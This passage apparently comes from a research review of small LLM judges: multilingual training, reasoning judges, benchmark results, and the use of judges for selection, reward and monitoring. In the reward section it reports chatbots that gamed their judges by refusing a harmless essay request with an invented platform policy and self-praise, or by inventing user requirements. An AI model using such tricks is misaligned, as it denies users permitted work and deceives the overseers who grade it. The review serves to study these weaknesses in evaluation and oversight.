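Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) come closest to a replication in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*. They translated the Feedback Collection into Spanish and Basque, trained three 8B models on it, and tested the judges on RECON and on FLASK, where the scores come from people. On Basque RECON, the average correlation was 0.57 without training, 0.64 after English training, 0.72 after Basque training and 0.77 after training on all three languages. So translated data helped, as Hercule's developers had found. On FLASK, correlations were poor and no choice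 of training language was clearly best. This supports the suspicion that RECON overstates the accuracy of judges trained on translated data.

The same study confirms Hercule's choice to leave the rubric in English. When tested with English rubrics, judges trained that way reached a correlation of 0.73 on RECON, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on fully translated examples.

It also has a more hopeful result for specialised backbones than Sarvam's loss to a general-purpose model. Latxa is a version of Llama 3.1 with further training in Basque. After English judge training, Latxa 8B reached 0.76 on Basque RECON, while ordinary Llama 8B reached 0.72 after training on Basque data. Latxa may have done better than Sarvam because its developers added Basque to a strong general model, while Sarvam was trained on Indian languages alone. For a developer with a limited budget, finding a good backbone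 already trained in the language looks like a better first step than translating 100,000 examples.

### From 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, and beyond

M-Prometheus comes in three sizes, each with an untuned counterpart. The first three rows of results are accuracies in percent.

| Test | 3B untuned | 3B judge | 7B untuned | 7B judge | 14B untuned | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-RewardBench, all pairs | 66.7 | 68.3 | 78.0 | 77.5 | 80.8 | 79.5 |
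| M-RewardBench, Chat Hard | 44.2 | 43.6 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 60.4 | 52.8 |
| MM-Eval | 57.9 | 63.8 | 66.1 | 69.7 | 68.2 | 77.3 |
| LitEval | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Going from 3B to 7B adds 9 to 11 points on M-RewardBench, and going from 7B to 14B adds only 2 or 3. For literary translation, training matters far more than size. M-Prometheus 3B beats the untuned 14B model and scores slightly higher than GPT-4o.

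The Chat Hard row is the most troubling. Untuned Qwen2.5 improves on these pairs with size, from below chance at 3B to 60% at 14B, but judge training removes most of the gain from the last increase in size. The 14B judge scores lower than its backbone in all 23 languages, and in English it scores 59% compared with the backbone's 66%. This comparison was missing for Prometheus 2 8x7B. Here, it shows that prompting the backbone works better on these pairs than using the judge.

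M-Prometheus 14B's nine-point gain on MM-Eval comes from Safety and from Language Hallucination, where accuracy rose from 73% to 78%. Accuracy fell from 75% to 66% on Chat, from 77% to 71% on Linguistics, and from 72% to 70% on Reasoning. Pombal and colleagues note that fine-tuning seems to help larger models less.

Zubiaga and colleagues pushed this to 70 billion parameters and found that the benefit turned into a loss. These are correlations with human scores on FLASK, a test unlike the training data:

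| Judge | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, untuned | 0.301 | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Latxa 8B, trained | 0.393 | 0.258 | 0.308 |
| Latxa 70B, untuned | 0.594 | 0.476 | 0.424 |
| Latxa 70B, trained | 0.440 | 0.350 | 0.336 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.477 | 0.413 | 0.318 |
| M-Prometheus | 0.339 | 0.356 | 0.227 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.684 | 0.577 | 0.606 |

Training helped the 8B model and hurt the 70B model in all three languages, although both improved on RECON. Another table in the paper gives the untuned 70B model lower scores, such as 0.524 in English, but these are still higher than the trained model's. The 70B judge gave the top score to more answers with each pass over the training data. It became slightly better at rating conciseness and readability and worse at rating logical correctness and factuality. Those losses resemble the weakness on Chat Hard, where a judge has to look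 past good presentation to find the mistake.

M-Prometheus also does worse than Prometheus 2 on FLASK in all three languages, even though only M-Prometheus had multilingual training. The two models differ in both backbone and training data, so the table doesn't show which difference explains the lower scores. M-Prometheus's advantage on MM-Eval and LitEval therefore doesn't extend to every multilingual test.

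Size does not reliably predict accuracy among small judges either. *FairJudge* (2026) reports that its judges with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters do well against much larger general-purpose models on its three benchmarks, but its developers caution that results do not improve steadily with size. Judge training is usually worthwhile for a model of 3 or 4 billion parameters. At 14 billion and above, a developer should first test the untuned backbone on the same task, because it may already be the better judge.

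## Small judges that reason before they answer

Few of the fine-tuned judges so far got much more than 60% of the Chat Hard pairs right, whatever their backbone or training data. Most write an explanation before the verdict, but they learned this mainly by imitating a larger model's feedback. A reasoning judge writes a longer chain of thought, in which it can try to solve the problem itself and check each answer against its solution. Models usually learn this through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching the right final answer.

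### The same model with thinking on and off

Qwen3, a family of general-purpose models from Alibaba, lets users turn this reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes without changing the weights. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small versions on RewardBench, showing each pair in both orders. The table gives accuracy in percent.

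| Category | 0.6B, off | 0.6B, on | 1.7B, off | 1.7B, on | 4B, off | 4B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 | 83.0 | 86.5 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 | 48.1 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 | 70.3 | 65.8 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 96.1 |
| Average | 51.9 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 89.7 |

Thinking added about ten points to the average at every size, but it narrowed the gaps between categories only in the larger models. The gap between the best and worst category fell from 35 points to 17 at 4B, and from 40 to 33 at 1.7B. At 0.6B it grew from 19 to 36, because thinking helped a lot on Chat and Reasoning but hardly at all on the other two categories.

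Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a minimum capacity, and they describe the 0.6B model as worse than random on Chat Hard and Safety. On Chat Hard, though, it was probably guessing. With thinking on, 7% of its verdicts there were unreadable. If the code counted those as errors, random guesses on the other 93% would give a score of 46.5%, almost exactly what the model got.

Turning on thinking in Qwen3-4B changed 22.5% of its Chat Hard verdicts from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong. On ordinary Chat the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so there is little reason to use it there. Some of the progress on Chat Hard comes from the newer model itself, since Qwen3-4B scored 13 points higher with thinking off than Prometheus 2 8x7B did in 2024.

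### Cheaper ways to help the judge

The team also tried to improve the judge without thinking. These are the results for the 4B model, with compute relative to the plain prompt:

| Method | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 79.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 1 |
| Majority of three verdicts | 80.0 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 83.6 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 8.2 |
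| Rubric | 84.0 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 89.7 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 1.8 |

Seven worked examples took more than four times as much compute as thinking and improved accuracy less than half as much. The compute figures somewhat overstate thinking's advantage, though, because a model reads its prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time. Thinking raised the compute spent on writing fourfold on Chat and sevenfold on Reasoning, so users will wait more than 1.8 times as long. Worked examples that stay the same from pair to pair also need processing only once, if the software stores the result.

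Giving the judge reference answers is close to the experiment suggested earlier for Prometheus 2, but with a different judge. The references raised Chat Hard accuracy by ten points for the 4B judge, three for the 1.7B and one for the 0.6B. So the lack of a reference does lower accuracy on these pairs, at least for a judge strong enough to use one.

On Safety, the rubric beat thinking by 8 points at 4B and by 13 at 1.7B. Jayarao and colleagues say a checklist helps because the task is to apply a policy. However, they wrote a separate rubric for each of RewardBench's source sets, and some of the safety sets contain only requests that call for a refusal, or only harmless ones. A rubric written for such a set can give away the answer. A company grading real traffic doesn't know beforehand which kind of request it will get, so 95% accuracy is probably too optimistic.

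### Position, bandwagon and other biases

To test for bias, the team changed something irrelevant in 1,000 RewardBench items and measured how often the 4B model kept its verdict. The position test swaps the two answers. The bandwagon test adds a claim that 90% of people prefer one of them, and the identity test attributes an answer to Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert. Another test adds a demographic label, and another adds an unrelated remark about volunteering at an animal shelter. In the verbosity test, another model pads the wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of unchanged verdicts.

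| Test | All categories, off | All categories, on | Chat Hard, off | Chat Hard, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 83.4 | 91.3 | 72.8 | 80.0 |
| Bandwagon | 86.6 | 91.8 | 79.2 | 84.4 |
| Identity | 91.2 | 93.2 | 85.7 | 83.7 |
| Demographic label | 87.8 | 93.2 | 79.3 | 87.9 |
| Unrelated remark | 89.2 | 93.8 | 84.1 | 89.1 |
| Verbosity | 73.9 | 83.5 | 59.5 | 71.9 |

Thinking made the model steadier on average in every test. The one exception on Chat Hard was identity, which dropped two points. With a sample this small, that drop could easily be chance.

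Some of these changes come from sampling rather than bias, as the judge would change a few verdicts even on identical input. The animal-shelter remark serves as a rough control, since nobody would expect it to favour an answer. Position and padding are larger problems than the bandwagon claim or naming the author. In either mode, the bandwagon claim changed only two or three more verdicts in a hundred than the control did. With thinking off, naming the author changed no more verdicts than the control.

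Answer order also affects how to read the accuracy figures. With thinking on, the 4B model reversed about 20% of its Chat Hard verdicts when the answers swapped places. It is right in only one order on each of those pairs, so subtracting half of the 20% from its 78.8% accuracy gives the share of pairs it judges correctly in both orders, about 69%. With thinking off, the same calculation gives about 46%.

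### Thinking in 23 languages

Jayarao and colleagues repeated the comparison for the 4B model on a random fifth of M-RewardBench.

| Category | English, off | English, on | 23 languages, off | 23 languages, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| Chat Hard | 60.1 | 78.8 | 56.5 | 67.3 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 78.6 | 83.0 |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 96.1 | 73.3 | 93.6 |

Accuracy rose in all 23 languages on Chat Hard and Reasoning, and in all but Vietnamese on Safety. On Chat, it fell in twelve languages. The newer backbone had already removed most of the language gap on Chat. In Hindi, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on Chat pairs was 95% with thinking off, compared with 65% for Prometheus 2 7B and 60% for Glider.

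The gain on Chat Hard was 19 points in English but averaged only 11 across the other languages. The model may reason less well about text in those languages, but the evidence is weak. The sample, a fifth of the test, has only about 81 Chat Hard pairs per language. If the team drew the same pairs for every language, the whole average depends on those 81.

The largest fall among 92 comparisons was in simplified Chinese, where thinking lowered Chat accuracy from 96% to 85%, a difference of about seven pairs out of 59. In traditional Chinese, accuracy rose by three points, so there is no good reason to think that reasoning harms Chinese grading in particular. M-RewardBench doesn't include Basque or Swahili, the languages in which several earlier judges preferred harmful answers, so the study can't show whether thinking would help in them.

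### How a judge learns to reason

Qwen3 learned to reason on general tasks. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained a model to reason about judging specifically. They started from Llama-3.1-8B and used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For each pair of answers, the model writes five judgments, each with its own chain of thought. A judgment earns 1 if it picks the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes each judgment more or less likely according to

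A = (r − mean of the five rewards)/(their standard deviation)

where r is the judgment's own reward. If two of the five are right, the mean is 0.4, so the right ones have a positive A and the wrong ones a negative one. If all five are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that pair. Nobody marks the reasoning itself. Adding a penalty for wrong verdicts or a reward for correct formatting brought no clear benefit.

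A method like this needs pairs of answers with a known winner. Whitehouse and colleagues made 22,000 such pairs without human raters. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the losing answer is one that fails to reach the known result. For 17,000 requests from real chatbot users, a model altered the request, and its answer to the altered version is the losing one. Similarly, *JURIST* (2026), a family of small judges for computer code, gets its labels by running the candidate programs against tests. For CompassJudger-2, Zhang and colleagues generated many chains of reasoning and trained on those that ended in the correct verdict.

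When training rewards only the verdict, a judge that guesses between two answers gets the reward half the time, whatever argument it wrote. One version of J1 gets the reward only if it is right in both orders of the answers, so independent guesses succeed only a quarter of the time. On JudgeBench, this lowered the share of verdicts that reversed when the answers were swapped from 27.7% to 26.0%, compared with 37.4% for untuned Llama. A version of J1 that scores each answer separately worked better. It can't have a position bias, and it gave tied scores on only 8% of pairs.

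*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes TIR-Judge, which can also run code while judging. The next table gives RewardBench accuracy for both judges. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, was trained on the same pairs as J1, but it learned from judgments prepared in advance rather than by reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
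|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 92.7 | 46.1 | 64.4 | 74.7 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 85.5 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 79.3 |
| J1 8B | 92.9 | 80.3 | 85.6 | 83.9 |
| TIR-Judge 4B | 95.0 | 75.2 | 88.9 | 91.6 |
| J1 70B | 96.1 | 90.1 | 91.9 | 94.9 |

J1 gained 34 points on Chat Hard and lost nothing on Chat, which judge training on Qwen2.5 had failed to do. But reasoning may not explain most of this gain. The altered requests in J1's training data closely resemble the adversarial pairs in Chat Hard, and Prometheus 2's data seems to lack such pairs. EvalPlanner was trained on the same pairs as J1 and did even better on Chat Hard. A version of Llama 8B that learned general reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 but had no judge training averaged only 73.7% on RewardBench, compared with 69.5% for untuned Llama and 85.7% for J1.

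Reinforcement learning seems to matter more when the wrong answer is on topic but contains a mistake. On JudgeBench, J1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, reached 42%, compared with 32% for untuned Llama and 30% for EvalPlanner.

### Harder tests

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and each pair combines a right answer with a wrong one. Because both come from the same model, their style does little to show which is right. A judge gets credit only if its verdict stays the same when the answers are swapped.

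Under this rule, a judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25%. Tan and colleagues describe most fine-tuned judges as below the random baseline, but Prometheus 2 scored 34.9% (7B) and 40.3% (8x7B), both above 25%. The rule greatly lowers the scores of judges with a position bias. In the J1 tests, untuned Llama-3.1-8B was right on 67% of pairs in one order, 42% in the other and 32% in both. Different scoring rules might explain part of the gap between the 23% and 58% that two teams reported for untuned Qwen2.5-7B.

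Tan and colleagues also asked models to solve the questions themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of them and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. The closeness of these scores is the best reason to expect reasoning to help a judge, since reasoning helps models solve such problems. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, had the highest score in the paper, 80.9%.

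TIR-Judge 8B, about the best of the small judges here, scores roughly 72%, although its developers may not have applied the same rule for swapped answers. The 4B version scores above 80% on mathematics and code but 61% on knowledge, where running a program can't supply a missing fact. By mid-2026, a system called OpenRS had the top JudgeBench score, 93.3%, on Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects published results.

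RewardBench 2 sets one right answer against three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. It has six domains. Focus follows the method behind the adversarial Chat Hard pairs, and precise instruction following tests whether an answer obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter u. Ties checks that a judge doesn't strongly prefer one of several equally correct answers. Malik and colleagues give these scores for the best small model in June 2025 and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large reasoning model from Google:

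| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The small model had the highest average, two points ahead of the best large one, the 72-billion-parameter judge LMUnit. The small model is a reward model, which returns only a number. Its 98% on Focus shows that a small model can learn to reject polished answers to the wrong question without writing out any reasoning. But it is 32 points worse at checking precise instructions, so the gap has shifted between categories more than it has narrowed. Gemini's clearest advantage is in mathematics.

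Small judges that write out their judgments score lower on this test. The best on Wizwand's *Reward Modeling on RewardBench 2 (test)* page in January 2026 was CE-RM-4B, with 76.3%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's 75.9%. Wizwand's later listing shows a top score of 92.1% but doesn't name the model.

A newer test is less favorable to small models. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, including Urdu, Hindi and Yoruba. Raters chose the better answer, or a tie, on five criteria. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three possible verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 49.4, while three general-purpose models of 4 to 8 billion parameters scored between 21.5 and 25.8. Calling every pair a tie would score 21.3. Between a quarter and well over a third of the small models' verdicts were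 missing or unreadable, so they did badly partly because they failed to follow the format. None of the three was a reasoning judge, so the result is little evidence of how well J1 or TIR-Judge would do.

### Where reasoning adds nothing or does harm

*SLMJury* appears to contradict the Qwen3 study. It asked small judges whether a solution was correct, allowing either 10 tokens or up to 8,192. On mathematics, the short verdict was more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges that could work both ways. On general tasks, reasoning was more accurate for 8 of the 13, and on a set of pronoun puzzles it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95%. The short verdict probably did well on mathematics because the judges were given the correct answer, so checking a solution mostly meant comparing two numbers. On RewardBench, the judge has to work out the answer first.

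The same study shows that a model that is good at checking solutions may be poor at scoring conversations. Phi-4 was the best at telling right solutions from wrong ones but came ninth at scoring conversations, where Phi-4-Reasoning, which is built on Phi-4, came first.

Longer reasoning can also lead a judge away from the question. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) describes cases in which a judge widened the scope of the evaluation and based its verdict on irrelevant points. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

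Mikhailov and colleagues found that asking judges for written reasons did not consistently bring them closer to human preferences, and that judges could give reasons that fully supported a verdict the human raters disagreed with. Explanations do seem to make weaker judges more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Qwen3-30B became much less consistent on difficult items when told to give only the verdict, while DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, stayed about as consistent or improved slightly.

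In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a 7B reasoning model chose among candidate answers to school mathematics problems. It beat a simple majority vote by one point on 500 questions but lost by ten points on another 30, while still scoring the candidates confidently. The loss is only three questions, but a one-point gain on the larger set is discouraging for a judge that takes much more computation than counting votes.

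Reasoning in the graded answers can also make judges less accurate. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weak judges often overrate a wrong answer when fluent reasoning comes with it. Strong judges were more selective, but reasoning that looked sound but contained an error could still mislead them.

Finally, a judge can reach its output limit before it gives a verdict. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages, reports that its developers' judge scored 88.3% on JudgeBench, but 83.7% when they capped its output at 4,096 tokens, because some judgments never reached a verdict. The developers have not checked the judge against the preferences of people who speak those languages. JudgeBench can't replace that check, because it measures whether a judge can spot a wrong answer to an exam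 or programming question.

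## Using a small judge to select, train and oversee other models

Suppose chatbot A gives a truly better answer than chatbot B on 70% of prompts, and a judge picks the better answer with probability a. A wins a comparison if its answer is better and the judge is right, or if its answer is worse and the judge is wrong. Its measured win rate is therefore

m = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a)

The last column below gives the number of pairs at which the measured lead equals the 95% margin of sampling error.

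| Judge's accuracy | A judge with about this accuracy | A's measured win rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 70% | 20 |
| 88% | Prometheus 2 7B on Spanish Chat | 65% | 40 |
| 53% | Glider on Hindi Reasoning | 51% | 6,700 |
| 40% | Prometheus 2 8x7B on Greek Chat Hard | 46% | 600, in favor of B |

A judge with accuracy a multiplies the better model's true lead over 50% by 2a − 1. A judge that is 88% accurate keeps about three quarters of the lead, and one that is 53% accurate keeps 6%. Below 50% accuracy the factor is negative, so the worse model wins, and more comparisons only make the wrong result look more certain. A developer with a 53% judge could in theory collect 6,700 pairs, but a bias of just over one point towards either model would then decide the result.

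### When errors depend on who wrote the answer

The formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate whichever model wrote the better answer. Suppose B writes longer, tidier answers and the judge is biased toward them, so it is right on 95% of the pairs where B's answer is better but only 60% of those where A's is better. If A's answer is better in 70% of pairs, the judge's overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 70.5%. But A's measured win rate is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 43.5%, so B appears to be the better model. If the judge were 70.5% accurate on both kinds of pair, A's measured win rate would be 58%.

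Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real reversal of this kind with two judges much larger than Prometheus 2 7B or Glider. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B marked the answers right or wrong. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but it was 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate according to the two judges' raw marks, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen.

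Such errors follow some patterns. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family, because a judge tends to mark a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, which matters for small judges because they often grade stronger models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between a judge's scores and the graded models' similarity to the judge. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for accuracy, and it was stronger for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters. But judges don't always favor related models. Gemma 4 31B ranked Gemma 3 below Qwen when Gemma 3 was ahead.

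Collecting more verdicts can't reveal such a bias. If longer answers keep winning, they may be better, or the judge may favor length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparison data alone can't separate these two explanations. It proposes adding a few trusted labels for each judge and task, or showing the judge the same content presented in different ways.

### Picking the best of 30 answers

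In best-of-n selection, the judge picks one answer from many by the same model. Pombal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write 30 answers to each of 500 requests in French, Chinese and Hindi. Each judge scored every answer, and the team kept that judge's highest-scoring answer to each request, breaking ties at random. Llama-3.3-70B then compared the selected answers with reference answers by Qwen2.5-72B. From these comparisons, the team estimated how often the selected answers would beat the single answer that Qwen2.5-3B gives by default. A win rate of 50% means the judge did not help.

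| Judge | MM-Eval accuracy | Win rate, French | Win rate, Chinese | Win rate, Hindi | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 7B | 69.7 | 65.6 | 55.3 | 78.2 | 66.4 |
| Hercule | 49.2 | 61.0 | 56.0 | 77.5 | 64.9 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 77.3 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 81.8 | 64.4 |
| M-Prometheus 3B | 63.8 | 60.8 | 51.4 | 76.9 | 63.0 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 64.3 | 61.6 | 51.9 | 74.9 | 62.8 |
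| Prometheus 2 7B | 60.9 | 57.9 | 51.6 | 78.2 | 62.6 |
| Glider | 57.5 | 56.0 | 46.1 | 69.5 | 57.2 |
| Untuned Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1 | 52.7 | 46.4 | 68.5 | 55.9 |
| Untuned Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 53.3 | 49.0 | 61.6 | 54.6 |
| Untuned Qwen2.5-3B | 57.9 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 54.3 |

Hercule has the lowest MM-Eval accuracy of the ten judges, at chance level, but the second-highest win rate. Untuned Qwen2.5-14B ranks third on MM-Eval and second to last on win rate. Across the ten judges, the correlation between MM-Eval accuracy and average win rate is only 0.13. The correlation between average win rate and LitEval, the literary translation test, is 0.66, but with only ten judges, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

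LitEval may be the better guide because it also requires the judge to score answers one at a time. A judge that gives 20 of the 30 answers a 4 and none a 5 leaves the choice among those 20 to chance. Counting the ties would test this explanation. Hercule's preference for harmful answers on the Safety pairs also lowers its MM-Eval average, but that preference probably matters little when most requests are ordinary.

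Son and colleagues claim that MM-Eval does predict best-of-n performance. They had five reward models choose among 32 solutions, again written by Qwen2.5-3B, to competition mathematics problems in several languages. MM-Eval scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the reward models' success, compared with 23% for RewardBench and less than 1% for M-RewardBench. But with only five models, the correlation of 0.92 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to nearly 1. The claim may still hold for reward models, which give each answer a number whether they are comparing two answers or choosing among 32. The M-Prometheus results are a good reason not to extend it to judges that write out their verdicts.

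Those results are limited because no person graded the selected answers. If Llama-3.3-70B shares the judges' bias toward detail and layout, some of the gain comes from that bias. Hercule is also built on a Llama model, so the grader may favor its choices. In Hindi, even the untuned 3B model reached 64%, so a random pick from the 30 answers might beat the default one. The published results don't include a random pick for comparison.

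In Chinese, the answers Glider picked were probably no better or worse than the default answers. Their win rate was 46%, and with 500 requests the margin of error is about four points. Glider's picks won more often in French and Hindi.

The choice of training data again mattered, but it affected win rates differently from benchmark scores. Qwen2.5-7B trained on English grading data had a win rate of 61.4%. Adding machine-translated data in three languages raised it to 66.5%, and adding data written in those languages raised it to 68.7%, the highest in the paper. That last judge got only 57% of MM-Eval's Chat pairs right, the lowest score among the training mixtures, so a developer choosing by Chat score would have rejected the judge with the highest win rate.

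### Using a judge's scores as a training reward

Choosing among 30 drafts exploits a judge's errors only to a limited extent, because the judge's scores don't affect how the model writes the drafts. Reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the model using the judge's scores, so any kind of bad answer that scores well becomes more common.

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in March 2026 in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used scores from gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as a substitute for ground truth. To make the judges, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. The judges without reasoning had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion, and were also trained on reasoning written by gpt-oss-120b. Each judge then supplied the reward for training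 chatbots of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b graded the chatbots' answers to 1,000 new requests.

All the judges without reasoning failed. The scores they gave the chatbots climbed towards 9, while gpt-oss-120b's scores rose at first and then fell sharply. This is reward hacking, in which training finds answers that score well without being good. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot didn't either.

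An ordinary test of the judges would have given no warning. On new answers, the 14B judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b at 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, slightly above the 4B reasoning judge's 0.86. Yet chatbots trained with the 4B or 8B reasoning judge kept improving by gpt-oss-120b's scores, slowly at first and then quickly after roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps. (With the 1.7B reasoning judge, the scores eventually fell.)

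The team then read the answers of one of these successful chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B trained with the 4B reasoning judge. In one case, a user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The chatbot refused, saying that platform policy prohibited writing text. It then added a line that looked like the end of its answer, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned the request. The large judge gave the answer a 9. The chatbot used the same strategy in all 100 examples the team examined. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

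The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. When GPT-4.1 graded the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, the same chatbot scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 with 85.2%. Another Llama chatbot, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests. This chatbot added invented requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and the competing answer did not, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real.

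Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised the untuned 14B judge's agreement from 0.42 to 0.61, but chatbots trained with a fine-tuned version of the judge that used such rubrics still exploited it. Longer reasoning seemed to help more. Judges that reasoned for about 40 tokens led to worse reward hacking than those that used 200, and those that used nearly 1,000 produced the chatbots that gpt-oss-120b scored highest. But gpt-oss-120b had wrongly given high scores to the fake refusals, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer chatbots trained with reasoning judges.

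### Risks in oversight

A company might use a small judge to monitor a chatbot in service and flag bad answers for people to review. If the judge learned from a larger model's grades, checking it against that model can be falsely reassuring, because the two may make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues' results hint at this. They also trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. The 4B version agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well as the 4B judge trained on that reasoning, at 0.85, but the chatbots trained with it fooled only the small judge. Copying the large model's reasoning may also have copied its weaknesses, so that an answer that fooled one fooled the other. Alternatively, the copied reasoning may just have made the small judges harder to fool with simpler tricks.

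Using a second judge from another developer may not solve the problem. GPT-4.1 also misjudged the fake refusals. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites Rao and Callison-Burch's study of JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict with probabilities and no text. Three other low-priced judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

Another problem arises when a judge is weaker than the model it grades. Li and colleagues compared JEV with GPT-6 Astra and measured each item's difficulty by how many of 13 other judges got it wrong. On items that all 13 got right, both models were right more than 99% of the time. On items that six to nine of the 13 got wrong, JEV's accuracy was 15 points lower than GPT-6's. JEV was about as accurate as GPT-6 when the text contained what was needed for the verdict, as with refusals or claims that came with evidence. On logic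 puzzles, where a judge has to work out the answer, JEV scored 68% and GPT-6 scored 96%. As chatbots take on harder work, more of their answers will need a judge that can work out the answer itself.

Averages can also hide a failure in one language. Glider is right on 76% of Safety pairs in French and 49% in Turkish. If 95% of a company's conversations were in French and 5% in Turkish, its overall accuracy would be 75%, which would not show that the Turkish verdicts were no better than guesses. A judge that usually picks the harmful answer, as Prometheus 2 8x7B does in Basque, would let through more harmful answers than choosing at random.

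### How many human labels a developer needs

A developer can find such failures by having people label a sample of real cases and comparing the judge's verdicts with theirs. The number of labels needed for a margin of d is at most

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / d²

This gives about 100 labels for a margin of 10 points and 385 for 5 points. Each category in each language needs its own sample, so a company with four categories and five languages needs about 2,000 labels for a 10-point margin and 7,700 for a 5-point margin. It makes sense to start with 100 per combination, which is enough to tell a judge that is right 88% of the time from one that is guessing. The company can then add more where the result is close to the accuracy it requires.

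English labels can't replace labels in other languages. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method for matching a judge's confidence to its accuracy in different groups of cases, but warns that it may not work for groups missing from the labeled data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends a separate check for each combination of judge and graded model, which multiplies the work again. A random sample of conversations will also contain few well-written answers to the wrong question, so a developer should collect some deliberately and report the judge's accuracy on them separately.

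### Correcting the measured rate

Once the judge's accuracy is known, the arithmetic can run backwards. The true win rate is

w = (m + a − 1)/(2a − 1)

With m = 65.2% and a = 88%, the correction returns the original 70%. If the 88% comes from 100 labels, its margin is about 6 points, so the corrected win rate could be anywhere from 67% to 74%, still clearly above 50%. If the judge's accuracy is 53%, a one-point error in m changes the corrected win rate by 17 points. With 100 labels, the judge's true accuracy could be anywhere from 43% to 63%, so even the direction of the correction would be uncertain.

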